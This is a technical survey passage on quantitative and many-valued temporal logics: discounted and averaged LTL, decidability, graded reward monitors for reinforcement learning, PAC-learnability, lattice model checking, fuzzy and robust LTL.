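| The part of CTL with only EX, EF, AX and AG, with the same assertions | Decidable |
| LTL with LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c and LimSupAvg(v) ≥ c | Decidable |
| LTL with averaging operators | Undecidable, even to approximate the value |

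The first undecidability result uses a reduction from counter machines, as for min-plus automata. The model's states are the lines of a program with two counters. The variable x is +1 at lines that add to the first counter, −1 at lines that subtract from it, and 0 elsewhere, and y does the same for the second counter. Sum(x) and Sum(y) therefore equal the values of the two counters. An LTL formula can require that neither sum is ever negative, that every jump that tests whether a counter is 0 agrees with the corresponding sum, and that the program eventually halts. Some run of the model satisfies this formula exactly when the program halts. Since halting is undecidable for these programs, model checking for the logic is undecidable too.

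This argument needs a single run on which a condition on the sums holds at every step, which CTL expresses with EG. The decidable part of CTL has EF, "some run reaches a state where …", and its counterpart AG, but not EG. Whether a run can reach a state with a given sum depends only on how many times it goes round each cycle, not on the order of the cycles. Linear equations over whole numbers can express these counts, and such equations belong to Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition, which is decidable. Boker and colleagues prove that finitely many patterns of cycles cover all the runs, and they can also restrict the accumulation to chosen stretches of a run, so a formula can limit the average wait between a request and its answer.

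Long-run averages remain decidable in LTL for another reason. Since they ignore any finite beginning, an assertion such as LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c is either true at every step of a run or false at every step. A formula therefore cannot use it to read a counter in the middle of a computation. The robot's manager can write

G(request → F answer) ∧ LimInfAvg(punctual) ≥ 0.99,

which combines a requirement that no limit-average automaton can express with a long-run average. Bouyer and colleagues' operators are more powerful because they average the values of subformulas, and those values can themselves be averages over part of the run. Even the simple ⊕ of LTL[F] causes undecidability once a formula can also discount values by delay, as Almagor and colleagues show.

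### Graded formulas as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a formula's value can replace the hand-written reward. Adalat and Belardinelli do this with a finite-word logic that they also call LTLf[F], but its only functions are minimum, maximum and 1 − x, so the grades come from the propositions. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, *balanced* is 1 when the pole is upright and falls linearly to 0 at 0.209 radians. The user assigns each formula a weight outside the logic, and the learner receives the weighted sum of the formulas' values.

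The monitor for a formula is a finite-state machine with registers that store real numbers. It has one register for each subformula and updates every register at each step. The register for F φ keeps the highest value of φ so far, and the register for G φ keeps the lowest. For φ ∧ ψ, the monitor takes the smaller of the values of φ and ψ, and for ¬φ it subtracts the value of φ from 1. After each update, it outputs the value of the whole formula, multiplied by the weight. The number of monitor states grows linearly with the length of the formula.

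For FG φ and GF φ, the monitor outputs only the current value of φ. This is correct on finite words, where both formulas depend only on the last step. In CartPole, the specification FG reach_goal therefore works like an ordinary reward for being close to the goal.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared these monitors with Boolean monitors and with hand-written rewards in twelve environments. They used tabular Q-learning in the grid worlds and proximal policy optimisation, a method that trains a neural network, in the other six. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measured how much of the task it completed in each training episode. The averages, in percent, were:

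| Environment | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| CartPole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
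| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The graded monitor did better than the Boolean one in every environment except Frozen Lake, but the hand-written reward was the best of the three in nine environments. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that hand-written rewards sometimes use information that the agent cannot observe, while their monitors do not. In Acrobot, where the gain was largest, the graded specification also gives the goal a weight of 50 instead of 10 and adds a second formula that rewards speed, so grading alone does not explain the gain. In several grid worlds, both monitors use true-or-false propositions, so those results are little evidence about the effect of graded propositions.

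The register rules also fail on G(request → F answer), one of the robot's basic requirements, despite the paper's theorem that the reward register always equals the formula's value. The register for F answer starts at the beginning of the episode, not at the request. If the first request goes unanswered for one step, the G register drops to 0 and a later answer cannot raise it. If an answer comes before the first request, every later request counts as answered. None of the twelve specifications has this form.

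### The sum of values and the final value

The monitor emits the formula's running value at every step, and the learner maximises the discounted sum of these values. This sum can rank trajectories differently from the formula. Suppose the specification G level requires the delivery robot to keep its tray level for ten steps. On one trajectory, the tray tilts halfway at the first step and is level from then on, so the running minimum is 0.5 throughout. On another, the tray is perfectly level for nine steps and the robot drops it at the tenth.

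| Trajectory | Rewards | Sum without discounting | Sum with γ = 0.9 | Final value of G level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early tilt | 0.5 ten times | 5 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Dropped at the end | 1 nine times, then 0 | 9 | 6.1 | 0 |

The learner prefers to drop the tray. The construction allows a large negative reward for violating a safety formula, which would reverse this ranking, but the size needed depends on the length of the episode. Formulas with F have a similar problem, since a mediocre result early can earn more total reward than an excellent one near the end.

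The appendix shows that Adalat and Belardinelli rely on the summing. Many of their specifications include an always-true formula with weight −1 as a time penalty. This encourages speed only because the learner adds up the penalty at each step; if only the final value counted, every episode would lose 1, whatever its length. The appendix's proof that the method finds optimal strategies also uses the stream of rewards as the objective, so it does not show that those strategies maximise the formula's final value.

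A monitor could avoid the mismatch by emitting changes in the value. Let v₀ be the value at the start and vₜ the value after t steps. If the reward at step t is γvₜ − vₜ₋₁, the intermediate terms cancel in the discounted sum, and the return after T steps is γᵀv_T − v₀. For episodes of equal length, this ranks trajectories by their final value.

The other difficulty is that the learner can't see the registers, although the reward depends on them. Adalat and Belardinelli define the combined state as the monitor's state together with the environment's state, and leave out the registers. Suppose the specification is F near, where *near* grades how close the robot has come to a caller. Two robots may be in the same place with their monitors in the same state, although one has already reached 0.9 and the other only 0.2. If both move to a spot worth 0.6, the first gets a reward of 0.9 and the second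 0.6. The best action can differ too, as it did for the robot that had already delivered a heavy parcel. In the appendix's proof, Adalat and Belardinelli state that rewards depend only on the combined state, but they never add the registers to that state.

Including the register values in the state would repair the proof but enlarge the state space. If the only operators are minimum, maximum and 1 − x, a register can hold only 0, 1, the value of a proposition, or 1 minus such a value. If the propositions have finitely many values and the environment has finitely many states, the enlarged state space is also finite, but it can grow exponentially with the number of registers. For continuous propositions, such as the angle of a pole, it is infinite, and the learner has to treat the registers as extra numerical inputs.

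## Discounted temporal operators

The formula G(request → F answer) has the same value whether the robot answers at once or after a week. Quality operators can grade the delay, but only by listing steps one at a time, so each such formula stops distinguishing delays beyond some length. A discounted operator grades delays of any length because its value keeps falling as the delay grows.

Luca de Alfaro, Thomas Henzinger and Rupak Majumdar brought discounting to verification in *Discounting the future in systems theory* (2003). They used the μ-calculus, a logic that computes temporal properties by repeating an operation until the result stops changing, and multiplied the value by a fixed factor at each repetition. In 2004, they and two colleagues added discounting and weighted averages to CTL, partly so that small changes in the model would cause only small changes in the values. *Discounting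 in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) built discounting into the operators of LTL.

### Definition and values

A discounting function η gives each delay 0, 1, 2, … a number between 0 and 1. It is strictly decreasing and tends to 0. The usual choice is η(i) = λⁱ with λ between 0 and 1, but 1/(i + 1) also qualifies. The logic keeps all of LTL, with minimum, maximum and 1 − x for "and", "or" and "not", and adds a discounted until:

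val(φ U_η ψ, i) = sup over j ≥ i of min{ η(j − i) · val(ψ, j), the lowest η(k − i) · val(φ, k) for i ≤ k < j }.

As in LTL, F_η φ abbreviates true U_η φ, and G_η φ abbreviates ¬F_η ¬φ. Their values are

- val(F_η φ, i) = sup over j ≥ i of η(j − i) · val(φ, j)
- val(G_η φ, i) = 1 − sup over j ≥ i of η(j − i) · (1 − val(φ, j)).

For a basic proposition p and the discount function η(i) = 0.9ⁱ, "eventually p" has the value 0.9ⁿ if p first holds at step n, and "always p" has the value 1 − 0.9ⁿ if p first fails at step n.

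| Step n | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F_0.9 p, if p first holds at step n | 1 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0 |
| G_0.9 p, if p first fails at step n | 0 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.995 | 1 |

### Late violations cost almost nothing

If the robot first enters the closed corridor at step 50, G_0.9 ¬corridor still has the value 0.995. Only the first violation counts, so the value is the same whether the robot then leaves the corridor or stays there for ever.

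Discounting can also let a system neglect requests without lowering its score. Suppose a request arrives every ten steps, starting at step 0, and the specification is G_0.9(request → F_0.9 answer). A robot that always answers after two steps falls short by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 on the first request, so the formula's value is 0.81. Another robot answers the first two requests after two steps and then stops permanently. Its first unanswered request, at step 20, falls short by 1, but discounting reduces this to 0.12. The largest discounted shortfall is still 0.19, so the second robot also scores 0.81.

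Sometimes a user wants to reward delay. Almagor and colleagues describe a disk whose error-correcting procedure introduces errors at first and repairs more of them the longer it runs. The formula `¬F_η terminate` correctly gives longer runs a higher value. A closed corridor is different because the manager wants the robot to stay out every day of the year.

Since the logic still contains the ordinary operators, the manager can write

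G ¬corridor ∧ G(request → F_0.9 answer).

This formula has value 0 if the corridor is ever visited, however late, and otherwise 0.9 to the power of the longest wait. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, handle the two kinds of requirement separately, outside the logic. They require an LTL formula to hold with probability 1 and maximise a discounted reward among the strategies that achieve this. Their method solves a mixed-integer linear program and requires the MDP's transition probabilities.

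### Deciding whether a value reaches a threshold

The formula G(request → F_0.9 answer) can take infinitely many values, so the automaton for LTL[F], which stores the value of every subformula, would need infinitely many states. A threshold makes the problem finite. F_0.9 answer is above 0.5 exactly when an answer comes by step 6, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48. G(request → F_0.9 answer) is at least 0.9³ = 0.729 exactly when every request gets an answer within three steps. Changing the threshold therefore changes the deadline without changing the formula. Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, call the depth beyond which nothing can change the verdict an *event horizon*.

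Almagor and colleagues turn a discounted formula into an automaton whose states are assertions such as "ψ > t". The assertion φ U_η ψ > t holds at the current step if either η(0) · ψ > t, or η(0) · φ > t and the same assertion holds at the next step with the discounting function shifted by one. Once the discounting function has fallen to t or below, the assertion is false and the automaton stops unfolding it.

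When t = 0 there is no horizon, and the automaton uses an ordinary LTL formula instead. This is exact only on lasso words. For example, the value of GF_0.9 answer is above 0 exactly when the waits between answers have an upper bound, and no finite automaton recognises that property. If a robot's waits keep doubling, it still answers infinitely often, but the formula's value is 0. The construction still works because a search for a counterexample only needs to consider lasso words.

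With exponential discounting, model checking against a threshold is PSPACE-complete, as for LTL. With slower discounting, events further in the future can still noticeably affect the value. The discount factor 0.9ⁱ stays above 0.001 for delays of up to 65 steps, while 1/(i + 1) does so for up to 998. Synthesis is only partially solved. If some controller keeps the value of every run strictly above a threshold v, the algorithm finds one that keeps every run's value at v or above.

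The same horizon makes a discounted prohibition weak. The value of G_0.9 ¬corridor is at least 0.9 if the robot stays out of the corridor for the first 22 steps, whatever it does later.

### Why averages make the problem undecidable

Someone who wants both a quick answer and a long time without breakdowns might average the values of the two requirements. Model checking stays decidable if the logic can multiply a value by a constant, but Almagor and colleagues prove that adding the averaging operator x ⊕ y = (x + y)/2 to the logic makes it undecidable for every discounting function.

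The average allows a formula to test whether two numbers are equal. Take a word with i copies of *a*, then j copies of *b*, then only *c*'s. The formula A = a U_η ¬a has the value η(i), and B = a U (¬a ∧ (b U_η ¬b)) has the value η(j). Then

(A ⊕ ¬B) ∧ (¬A ⊕ B)

has the value 1/2 − |η(i) − η(j)|/2. Since η is strictly decreasing, this is 1/2 if i = j and less otherwise. A word can record the run of a two-counter machine by writing each counter's value as a block of letters after each command. A formula can then compare neighbouring blocks and check that every command changed the counters correctly. Some word reaches the value 1/2 exactly when the program halts with both counters at 0, which no algorithm can decide.

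Errors in large counters have tiny effects, so an event horizon doesn't help here. With λ = 0.9, confusing 3 with 4 lowers the value to about 0.464, but confusing 30 with 31 lowers it only to about 0.498. By contrast, the 2004 discounted version of CTL includes averages and still has polynomial-time model checking, but it can express less.

### Schedules within a margin of the best

A user who accepts a small error can ignore such tiny differences. Nakagawa and Hasuo look for a path through a finite model whose value is within ε of the supremum over all paths. Even without averages, an exactly optimal path may not exist. Suppose the robot can use a charger only once, and the specification is G_0.9 F charge. If it charges at step n, F charge is true up to step n and false afterwards, so the value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. Charging later gives a higher value, but never charging gives 0. For ε = 0.01,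 the robot can charge at step 43, which gives a value within 0.01 of the supremum, 1.

A binary search over thresholds finds a suitable path when the logic has no averages. Adding averages would make each round of that search an undecidable problem, so Nakagawa and Hasuo use a different method. They ignore events that can change the value by at most ε, and build an automaton whose states have acceptance values between 0 and 1. A run's value is the highest acceptance value that occurs infinitely often, and an algorithm finds the best lasso much as it would find an accepting one in a Büchi automaton. The method also works for other quality operators that are continuous and never decrease when an argument increases.

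Averages produce large automata in practice. For F p₁ ⊕ F p₂ with discount factor 1/2, the automaton grew from 128 states at ε = 1/10 to 7,421 at ε = 1/100. With factor 3/5, it had 29,655 states at ε = 1/50, and the construction for ε = 1/100 timed out after two minutes. Both factors discount steeply, since at 1/2 an event seven steps away is worth less than 0.01. The method also assumes that the robot controls every choice in the model, with no opponent or randomness.

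### Why plain LTL resists learning guarantees

In reinforcement learning, the transition probabilities are unknown. A learning algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a strategy within ε of the best, after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

Suppose the robot waits for a lift that arrives at each step with probability either 0 or 0.001. The probability of "eventually the lift arrives" is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Yet even if the true probability is 0.001, the robot sees no lift in 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. The expected value of F_0.9 lift hardly differs between the two cases:

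0.001 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.999) ≈ 0.009, compared with 0.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a similar example with two actions. One leads to the goal with a small probability p, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The agent doesn't know which is which. Repeating the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, and repeating the wrong one reaches it with probability 0. If p is one in a million, the agent has only about a 1% chance of seeing the difference in 10,000 tries, and for any number of tries, some p is too small for the agent to reliably tell the actions apart. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it holds. "Answer now or at the next step" meets this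 condition, but "eventually answer" and "never enter the corridor" do not.

The impossibility holds only when nothing is known about the transition probabilities in advance. If an engineer can guarantee that every possible transition has a probability of at least, say, 0.001, learning guarantees for LTL become possible again.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that an objective is PAC-learnable if for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two trajectories with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. Discounting provides such a horizon, but the resulting guarantee covers only the discounted value. In the example with two actions, a learner that picks the trap loses almost no discounted value when p is tiny, so its strategy counts as near-optimal even though it never reaches the goal.

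The same condition is why late violations barely lower the value, since a trajectory that enters the corridor after step H must have nearly the same value as one that never does. Putting an undiscounted G ¬corridor back into the formula makes late violations count, but removes the learning guarantee.

### Learning discounted LTL

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) discounts every temporal operator by a factor below 1, including "next", so X_λ φ is worth λ times the value of φ at the next step. The goal is to find the strategy in an MDP with the highest expected satisfaction value.

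The proof of the learning guarantee ignores everything after T = log ε / log λ steps, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula, because later steps change the value by at most ε. The algorithm unrolls the MDP for T steps, adds the history of labels to the state, and gives the formula's value as a reward at the end. It then applies a known PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length. With λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, T is 44. Four propositions give 16 possible labels per step, so there could be about 10⁵³ histories. The construction is therefore far too large to run, though it proves that learning is possible in principle.

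If all the factors are equal, a reward machine is a better option. Alur and colleagues show how to build one whose discounted sum of rewards equals the formula's value on every infinite word:

- For a proposition p, the machine emits 1 − λ at every step if p holds at the first step, and 0 at every step otherwise. The rewards sum to 1 or 0.
- For ¬φ, it replaces each reward c in the machine for φ with 1 − λ − c.
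- For X_λ φ, it waits one step with reward 0 and then starts the machine for φ.
- For φ ∨ ψ, it runs both machines and stores the difference between their totals, divided by λⁿ after n steps. When the difference reaches 1, the lower total can never overtake the other, and the machine drops it.
- For F_λ φ, it starts a new copy of the machine for φ at every step and keeps those that could still have the highest total.

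For F_0.9 answer, the machine emits 0 until the first answer and 0.1 at every step from then on. If the first answer comes at step 5, the learner's return is 0.9⁵ × 0.1 × 10 ≈ 0.59. This return equals the formula's value, unlike with Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors.

These machines need only finitely many stored differences, although discounted-sum automata with λ = 0.9 can need infinitely many. Once a component machine enters a loop, it emits either 0 or 1 − λ at every step. When two machines are both in loops, their scaled difference either stays at 0 or grows until one of them is discarded.

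### When the discount factors differ

The manager may want one discount factor for promptness and another for the corridor. With a factor of 0.999, entering the corridor at step 50 lowers the value of the prohibition to 0.05, but the formula F_0.999 answer has nearly the same value for a quick answer as for a slow one. Using 0.9 for answers and 0.999 for the corridor avoids this problem, but Alur and colleagues show that with different factors, the best strategy may need infinite memory.

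Their example fits a robot that waits a random number of steps for a charger, then charges for as long as it likes, and then delivers. The specification is F_0.8 G_0.9 charging ∧ F_0.9 delivery. If the robot waits k steps and charges for m steps, the value is

min{ 0.8ᵏ(1 − 0.9ᵐ), 0.9ᵏ⁺ᵐ }.

Longer charging raises the first term and lowers the second, so the robot does best when they are roughly equal. After a wait of 1 step, it should charge for 7 steps; after 10, for 13; and after 20, for 23. Since the wait can be arbitrarily long, no finite memory is enough to choose the best charging time in every case. The manager probably never intended charging time to depend on the wait; this dependence results only from the two rates of decay.

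| Specification | Is finite memory always enough for a best strategy? | Exact algorithm if the probabilities are known | PAC learning if they are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | Yes | Yes | Impossible |
| Reward machine with discounting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discounted LTL, equal factors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discounted LTL, different factors | No | Open in 2023 | Yes |

Equal discount factors can also produce odd strategies. "Never enter the corridor, and eventually enter it" is a contradiction in LTL. But with both operators discounted by 0.9, the robot scores 0.48 by entering at step 7, and with 0.99 it scores almost 0.5 by entering at step 69. A user who writes contradictory requirements by mistake therefore sees a middling score instead of the 0 that would reveal the error.

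### Operators that expire at random

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) defines geometric LTL, which discounts the future by giving each temporal operator a fixed probability of expiring at every step. "Eventually p" succeeds if p occurs before the operator expires, and "always p" succeeds if p holds until then. A formula's value is its probability of success, taken over the randomness in both the environment and the expiry times.

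Geometric temporal logic is meant to let specifications keep their meaning when the environment changes. In one example, the first route to a goal always passes through a bad state once. The second avoids it with probability 1 − p, but with probability p leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever. If the task is to reach the goal without touching a bad state, the second route is better for every p below 1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and each step in a bad state incurs a penalty. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 gives the right choice. At p = 0.3, no penalty does, because the expected discounted number of bad steps on the second route is 1.5 times that on the first. The geometric formula "no bad state until the goal" still ranks the routes correctly, since its automaton records whether the agent has touched a bad state.

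In geometric LTL, each temporal operator expires independently at random. If operators continue at each step with probability 0.9, a single operator has the same value as in discounted LTL, so "eventually p" is worth 0.59 if p first occurs at step 5. But if *a* and *b* both first occur at step 5, F a ∧ F b is worth 0.59 × 0.59 ≈ 0.35 in geometric LTL and 0.59 in discounted LTL. Even F a ∧ F a is worth only 0.35 in geometric LTL, so repeating a requirement changes its value. Alur and colleagues also find the meaning of nested operators unclear. For "eventually φ", geometric LTL's construction starts a new attempt at φ only after the previous attempt has failed, whereas LTL considers φ from every step.

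### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on learning from temporal logic, including *SpecRLBench*, has kept the formula undiscounted. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discounts only the reward, which it designs so that the strategy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of satisfying the LTL formula. It leaves guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) replaces discounted rewards with long-run averages, on the grounds that discounting gives priority to a system's early behaviour. When the goal is to maximise the probability of satisfying an undiscounted formula, merely delaying a violation brings no benefit. However, Yang and colleagues' impossibility result applies to learning strategies for this goal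 unless something is known about the environment in advance.

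## Many-valued truth: lattices, fuzzy logic and robust LTL

A grade between true and false can mean that information is missing or conflicting, as when a camera failed and nobody knows whether the robot entered the closed corridor, or when two records of its route disagree. It can also reflect vagueness, as when everyone knows where the robot stopped but "near the caller" has no sharp boundary. If the robot definitely broke a rule, the grade can measure how badly. These three uses call for different sets of truth values and different rules for combining them.

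### Truth values for missing and conflicting information

Truth values need not lie on a single line from false to true. A *lattice* is a partially ordered set in which any two elements x and y have a least upper bound x ∨ y, called their join, and a greatest lower bound x ∧ y, called their meet. Join plays the part of "or" and meet the part of "and". The lattice is distributive if x ∧ (y ∨ z) = (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z) for all elements. A *De Morgan lattice* is a distributive lattice with a negation that satisfies

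¬¬x = x,  ¬(x ∧ y) = ¬x ∨ ¬y  and  ¬(x ∨ y) = ¬x ∧ ¬y.

The simplest lattice beyond true and false is 0 < 1/2 < 1, where 1/2 means "unknown" and is its own negation. Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking with Multi-Valued Logics*, evaluate "on every run, p eventually holds" on a small model. From a start state where p is false, one run moves to a state where p is unknown and stays there, and the other moves to a state where p is true. The formula has the value 1/2 because its truth depends on the unknown value of p. This logic can be too cautious. If p is unknown, "p or not p" also has the value 1/2, although it would be true whether p were true or false.

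Conflicting sources require a fourth truth value. Suppose the delivery robot goes from its base through a passage to the mail room and stays there. The facilities department counts the passage as part of the closed corridor and accepts a parcel left at the door as an answer. Reception disagrees on both points. A pair such as (0, 1) means "false according to facilities, true according to reception", and the operations apply to each component separately.

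| | Base | Passage | Mail room | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬corridor | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | G ¬corridor = (0, 1) |
| answer | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | F answer = (1, 0) |

The value of G ¬corridor ∧ F answer is (0, 1) ∧ (1, 0) = (0, 0). The departments disagree about each requirement, but they agree that the robot failed the job as a whole. The three-valued scale, with 1/2 for every disagreement, would lose this agreement because the whole job would also get the value 1/2.

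The same four-element lattice allows another negation, which swaps top and bottom and leaves the two middle values unchanged. This negation is suitable when the middle values mean "no information" and "contradictory information", since the negation of a claim nobody has checked is also unchecked.

### Reducing a lattice check to Boolean checks

Most model checkers expect Boolean models. Bruns and Godefroid show that a few Boolean checks are enough to find a value in any finite distributive lattice. Their method uses the *join-irreducible* elements, which are the elements other than the bottom one that are not the join of two different, smaller elements. Each of them serves as a threshold:

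1. Rewrite the formula so that negation applies only to basic propositions, and treat ¬p as a proposition in its own right.
2. For each join-irreducible element j, build a Boolean model in which a proposition is true at a state if its value there is at least j.
3. Check the formula on each of these models.
4. Take the join of all the elements j whose checks succeed. This is the formula's value.

In the example with two departments, the join-irreducible elements are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two Boolean models are the views of facilities and reception. Bruns and Godefroid accordingly call the thresholds "experts". The checks on both models fail, so the value is the bottom element, (0, 0).

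The method works because comparing values with a threshold j preserves "and" and "or". The meet x ∧ y is at least j exactly when x and y both are. If x ∨ y is at least j, distributivity gives j = (j ∧ x) ∨ (j ∧ y). Since j is join-irreducible, it equals one of these two parts, so x or y is at least j. The comparison does not preserve negation. On the three-valued scale, if p is unknown then p and ¬p both have the value 1/2, so both must be true in the Boolean model for the threshold 1/2, which Step 1 makes possible.

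The amount of computation grows with the number of join-irreducible elements instead of the number of truth values. Ten departments can produce 1,024 combinations of opinions, but only ten checks are needed. When 1,000 grades are ranked in a single line, 999 of them are join-irreducible, but a binary search finds the right grade in about ten checks.

In *Multi-Valued Symbolic Model-Checking* (2003), Chechik, Devereux and colleagues instead compute with lattice values directly. Their tool, XChek, takes a model and a formula in a many-valued version of CTL and, according to the *xchek user manual*, returns the degree to which the model satisfies the formula. Direct algorithms can save work on easy formulas. For a single proposition at the start state, they read one value, while the reduction may run a check for every threshold. Later work extended the use of join-irreducible elements beyond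 CTL and similar logics, to properties of single runs in *Model-Checking of Linear-Time Properties in Multi-Valued Systems* (2012) and to logics about what groups of agents can achieve in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023).

In 2007, Orna Kupferman and Yoad Lustig introduced lattice automata, in which each transition has a lattice value. The value of a run is the meet of its transitions' values, and the value of a word is the join of its runs' values. On finite words, these are weighted automata over a semiring with join as ⊕ and meet as ⊙.

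Inclusion is decidable for lattice automata but undecidable for min-plus automata. In a lattice automaton, a word's value is at least j exactly when some run uses only transitions worth at least j. So for each threshold j, an algorithm can keep only those transitions in both automata and check inclusion between the resulting Boolean automata. This method doesn't work for min-plus automata because their totals can grow without limit, while a meet always stays inside the finite lattice.

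### Three fuzzy conjunctions

Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini (2012), in *Fuzzy Time in LTL*, use power cuts to distinguish uncertainty from vagueness. "There will be a power cut tomorrow" may have a probability of 3.8%, but by the day after tomorrow everyone will know whether it was true. "The number of power cuts tomorrow will be low" may still be only partly true after someone has counted them, because "low" has no exact boundary.

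Fuzzy logic gives such statements truth values in [0, 1]. Its "and" is a *t-norm*, an operation that is commutative and associative, never decreases when an argument increases, and satisfies x ∧ 1 = x. Three t-norms are standard:

| Logic | x ∧ y | x ∨ y | x → y | 0.8 ∧ 0.7 | 0.8 → 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Product | xy | x + y − xy | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y/x | 0.56 | 0.875 |
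| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Each conjunction in the table determines its implication, since x → y is the largest z for which x ∧ z ≤ y. LTL[F] uses the implication max(1 − x, y), which does not follow this rule. When p has the value 0.5, this implication gives "if p then p" the value 0.5, whereas all three in the table give it 1.

On the values 0 and 1, the three logics agree with ordinary logic. For two intermediate values they differ only moderately, but a temporal operator repeats the conjunction at every step. Frigeri and colleagues define "always p" as the limit of p's conjunction over more and more steps. If p is worth 0.99 at every step, the results are:

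| Steps | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| Endless run | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

In Łukasiewicz logic, "always p" is 1 minus the sum of p's shortfalls from 1 at each step, or 0 if that sum exceeds 1. The right choice of conjunction depends on what 0.99 means. If it is the robot's chance of getting through a step without a fault, and the steps are independent, the product correctly gives 0, because the robot will almost surely have a fault at some point. If 0.99 measures how level the robot carries its tray, a value of 0 makes no sense, because the tray is almost perfectly level throughout.

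"Eventually" has the opposite problem, because it repeats the disjunction. Suppose *near* has value 0.01 at the far end of the building, and the robot stays there for ever. F near then has value 0.01 under the maximum but 1 under the product and Łukasiewicz disjunctions, which give the robot the top score for reaching the caller even though it never moves.

Accumulation makes more sense if the values represent evidence. *Time to Reason* (2026) uses fuzzy versions of LTLf in neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logical rules. There, F φ measures the evidence that φ holds at some point in the rest of a finite trace by combining the evidence from every remaining step. The choice of conjunction also affects which operators one can define from others. In LTL, "weak until" (φ holds until ψ does, or for ever if ψ never does) is an abbreviation. In *Time to Reason*, it is still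 an abbreviation in Gödel logic, but in general it needs its own definition.

### "Soon" and "almost always"

Earlier fuzzy temporal logics made the propositions vague but kept the time operators exact. In Lamine and Kabanza's version, "no power cut this week" takes its minimum truth value over the week, so a single full power cut reduces it to 0. Frigeri and colleagues make the time operators vague. The designer supplies an *avoiding function* η, which starts at η(0) = 1 and strictly decreases until it reaches 0 after finitely many steps, for example with values 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0.

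"Soon p" gives p its full value at the next step, 0.9 of its value one step later, 0.6 after that, and so on, and combines these numbers by disjunction. "Within t steps" does the same but starts the penalty only after the deadline. If the robot answers twice, at delays worth 0.6 and 0.2, "soon answer" is worth 0.6 under the maximum and 0.8 under the Łukasiewicz disjunction, where the second, very late answer partly makes up for the lateness of the first.

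The value of "almost always p" is the highest result obtainable by ignoring some number j of steps, taking the conjunction of p over the rest, and multiplying by the penalty factor η(j). If p is either true or false at each step, the value is η of the number of failures. With the function above, one late answer gives a value of 0.9, two give 0.6, three give 0.2, and four or more give 0.

If all propositions are either true or false and η(1) = 0, the logic becomes ordinary LTL. Frigeri and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are arbitrary and many variants are possible. They also note that a designer might want one avoiding function for delays and another for failures.

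### Five grades of "always"

Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, wanted to grade behaviour without requiring numbers from the designer. They started from the implication "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system meets its guarantee". In LTL, a single violation of the assumption makes the implication true, whatever the system does. They wanted a small violation of the assumption to allow only a small violation of the guarantee.

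To define "small", they looked at the ways in which G p can fail. They evaluate four LTL formulas, G p, FG p, GF p and F p, and write the results as four binary digits. Each formula implies the next, so only five combinations are possible:

| Value | Strongest formula that holds | Failures of p |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | Always p | None |
| 0111 | Eventually always p | Finitely many |
| 0011 | Infinitely often p | Infinitely many, but so are the successes |
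| 0001 | At least once p | All but finitely many steps |
| 0000 | Never p | Every step |

The choice of five values can be justified by two properties of the temporal operators. Whether G p holds depends on how many steps satisfy p and how many do not, but not on their order. LTL formulas that use only G and F also cannot detect whether a state lasts for one step or several. If we ignore both order and such repetition, every infinite sequence of successes and failures reduces to one of five patterns, which are the five rows of the table.

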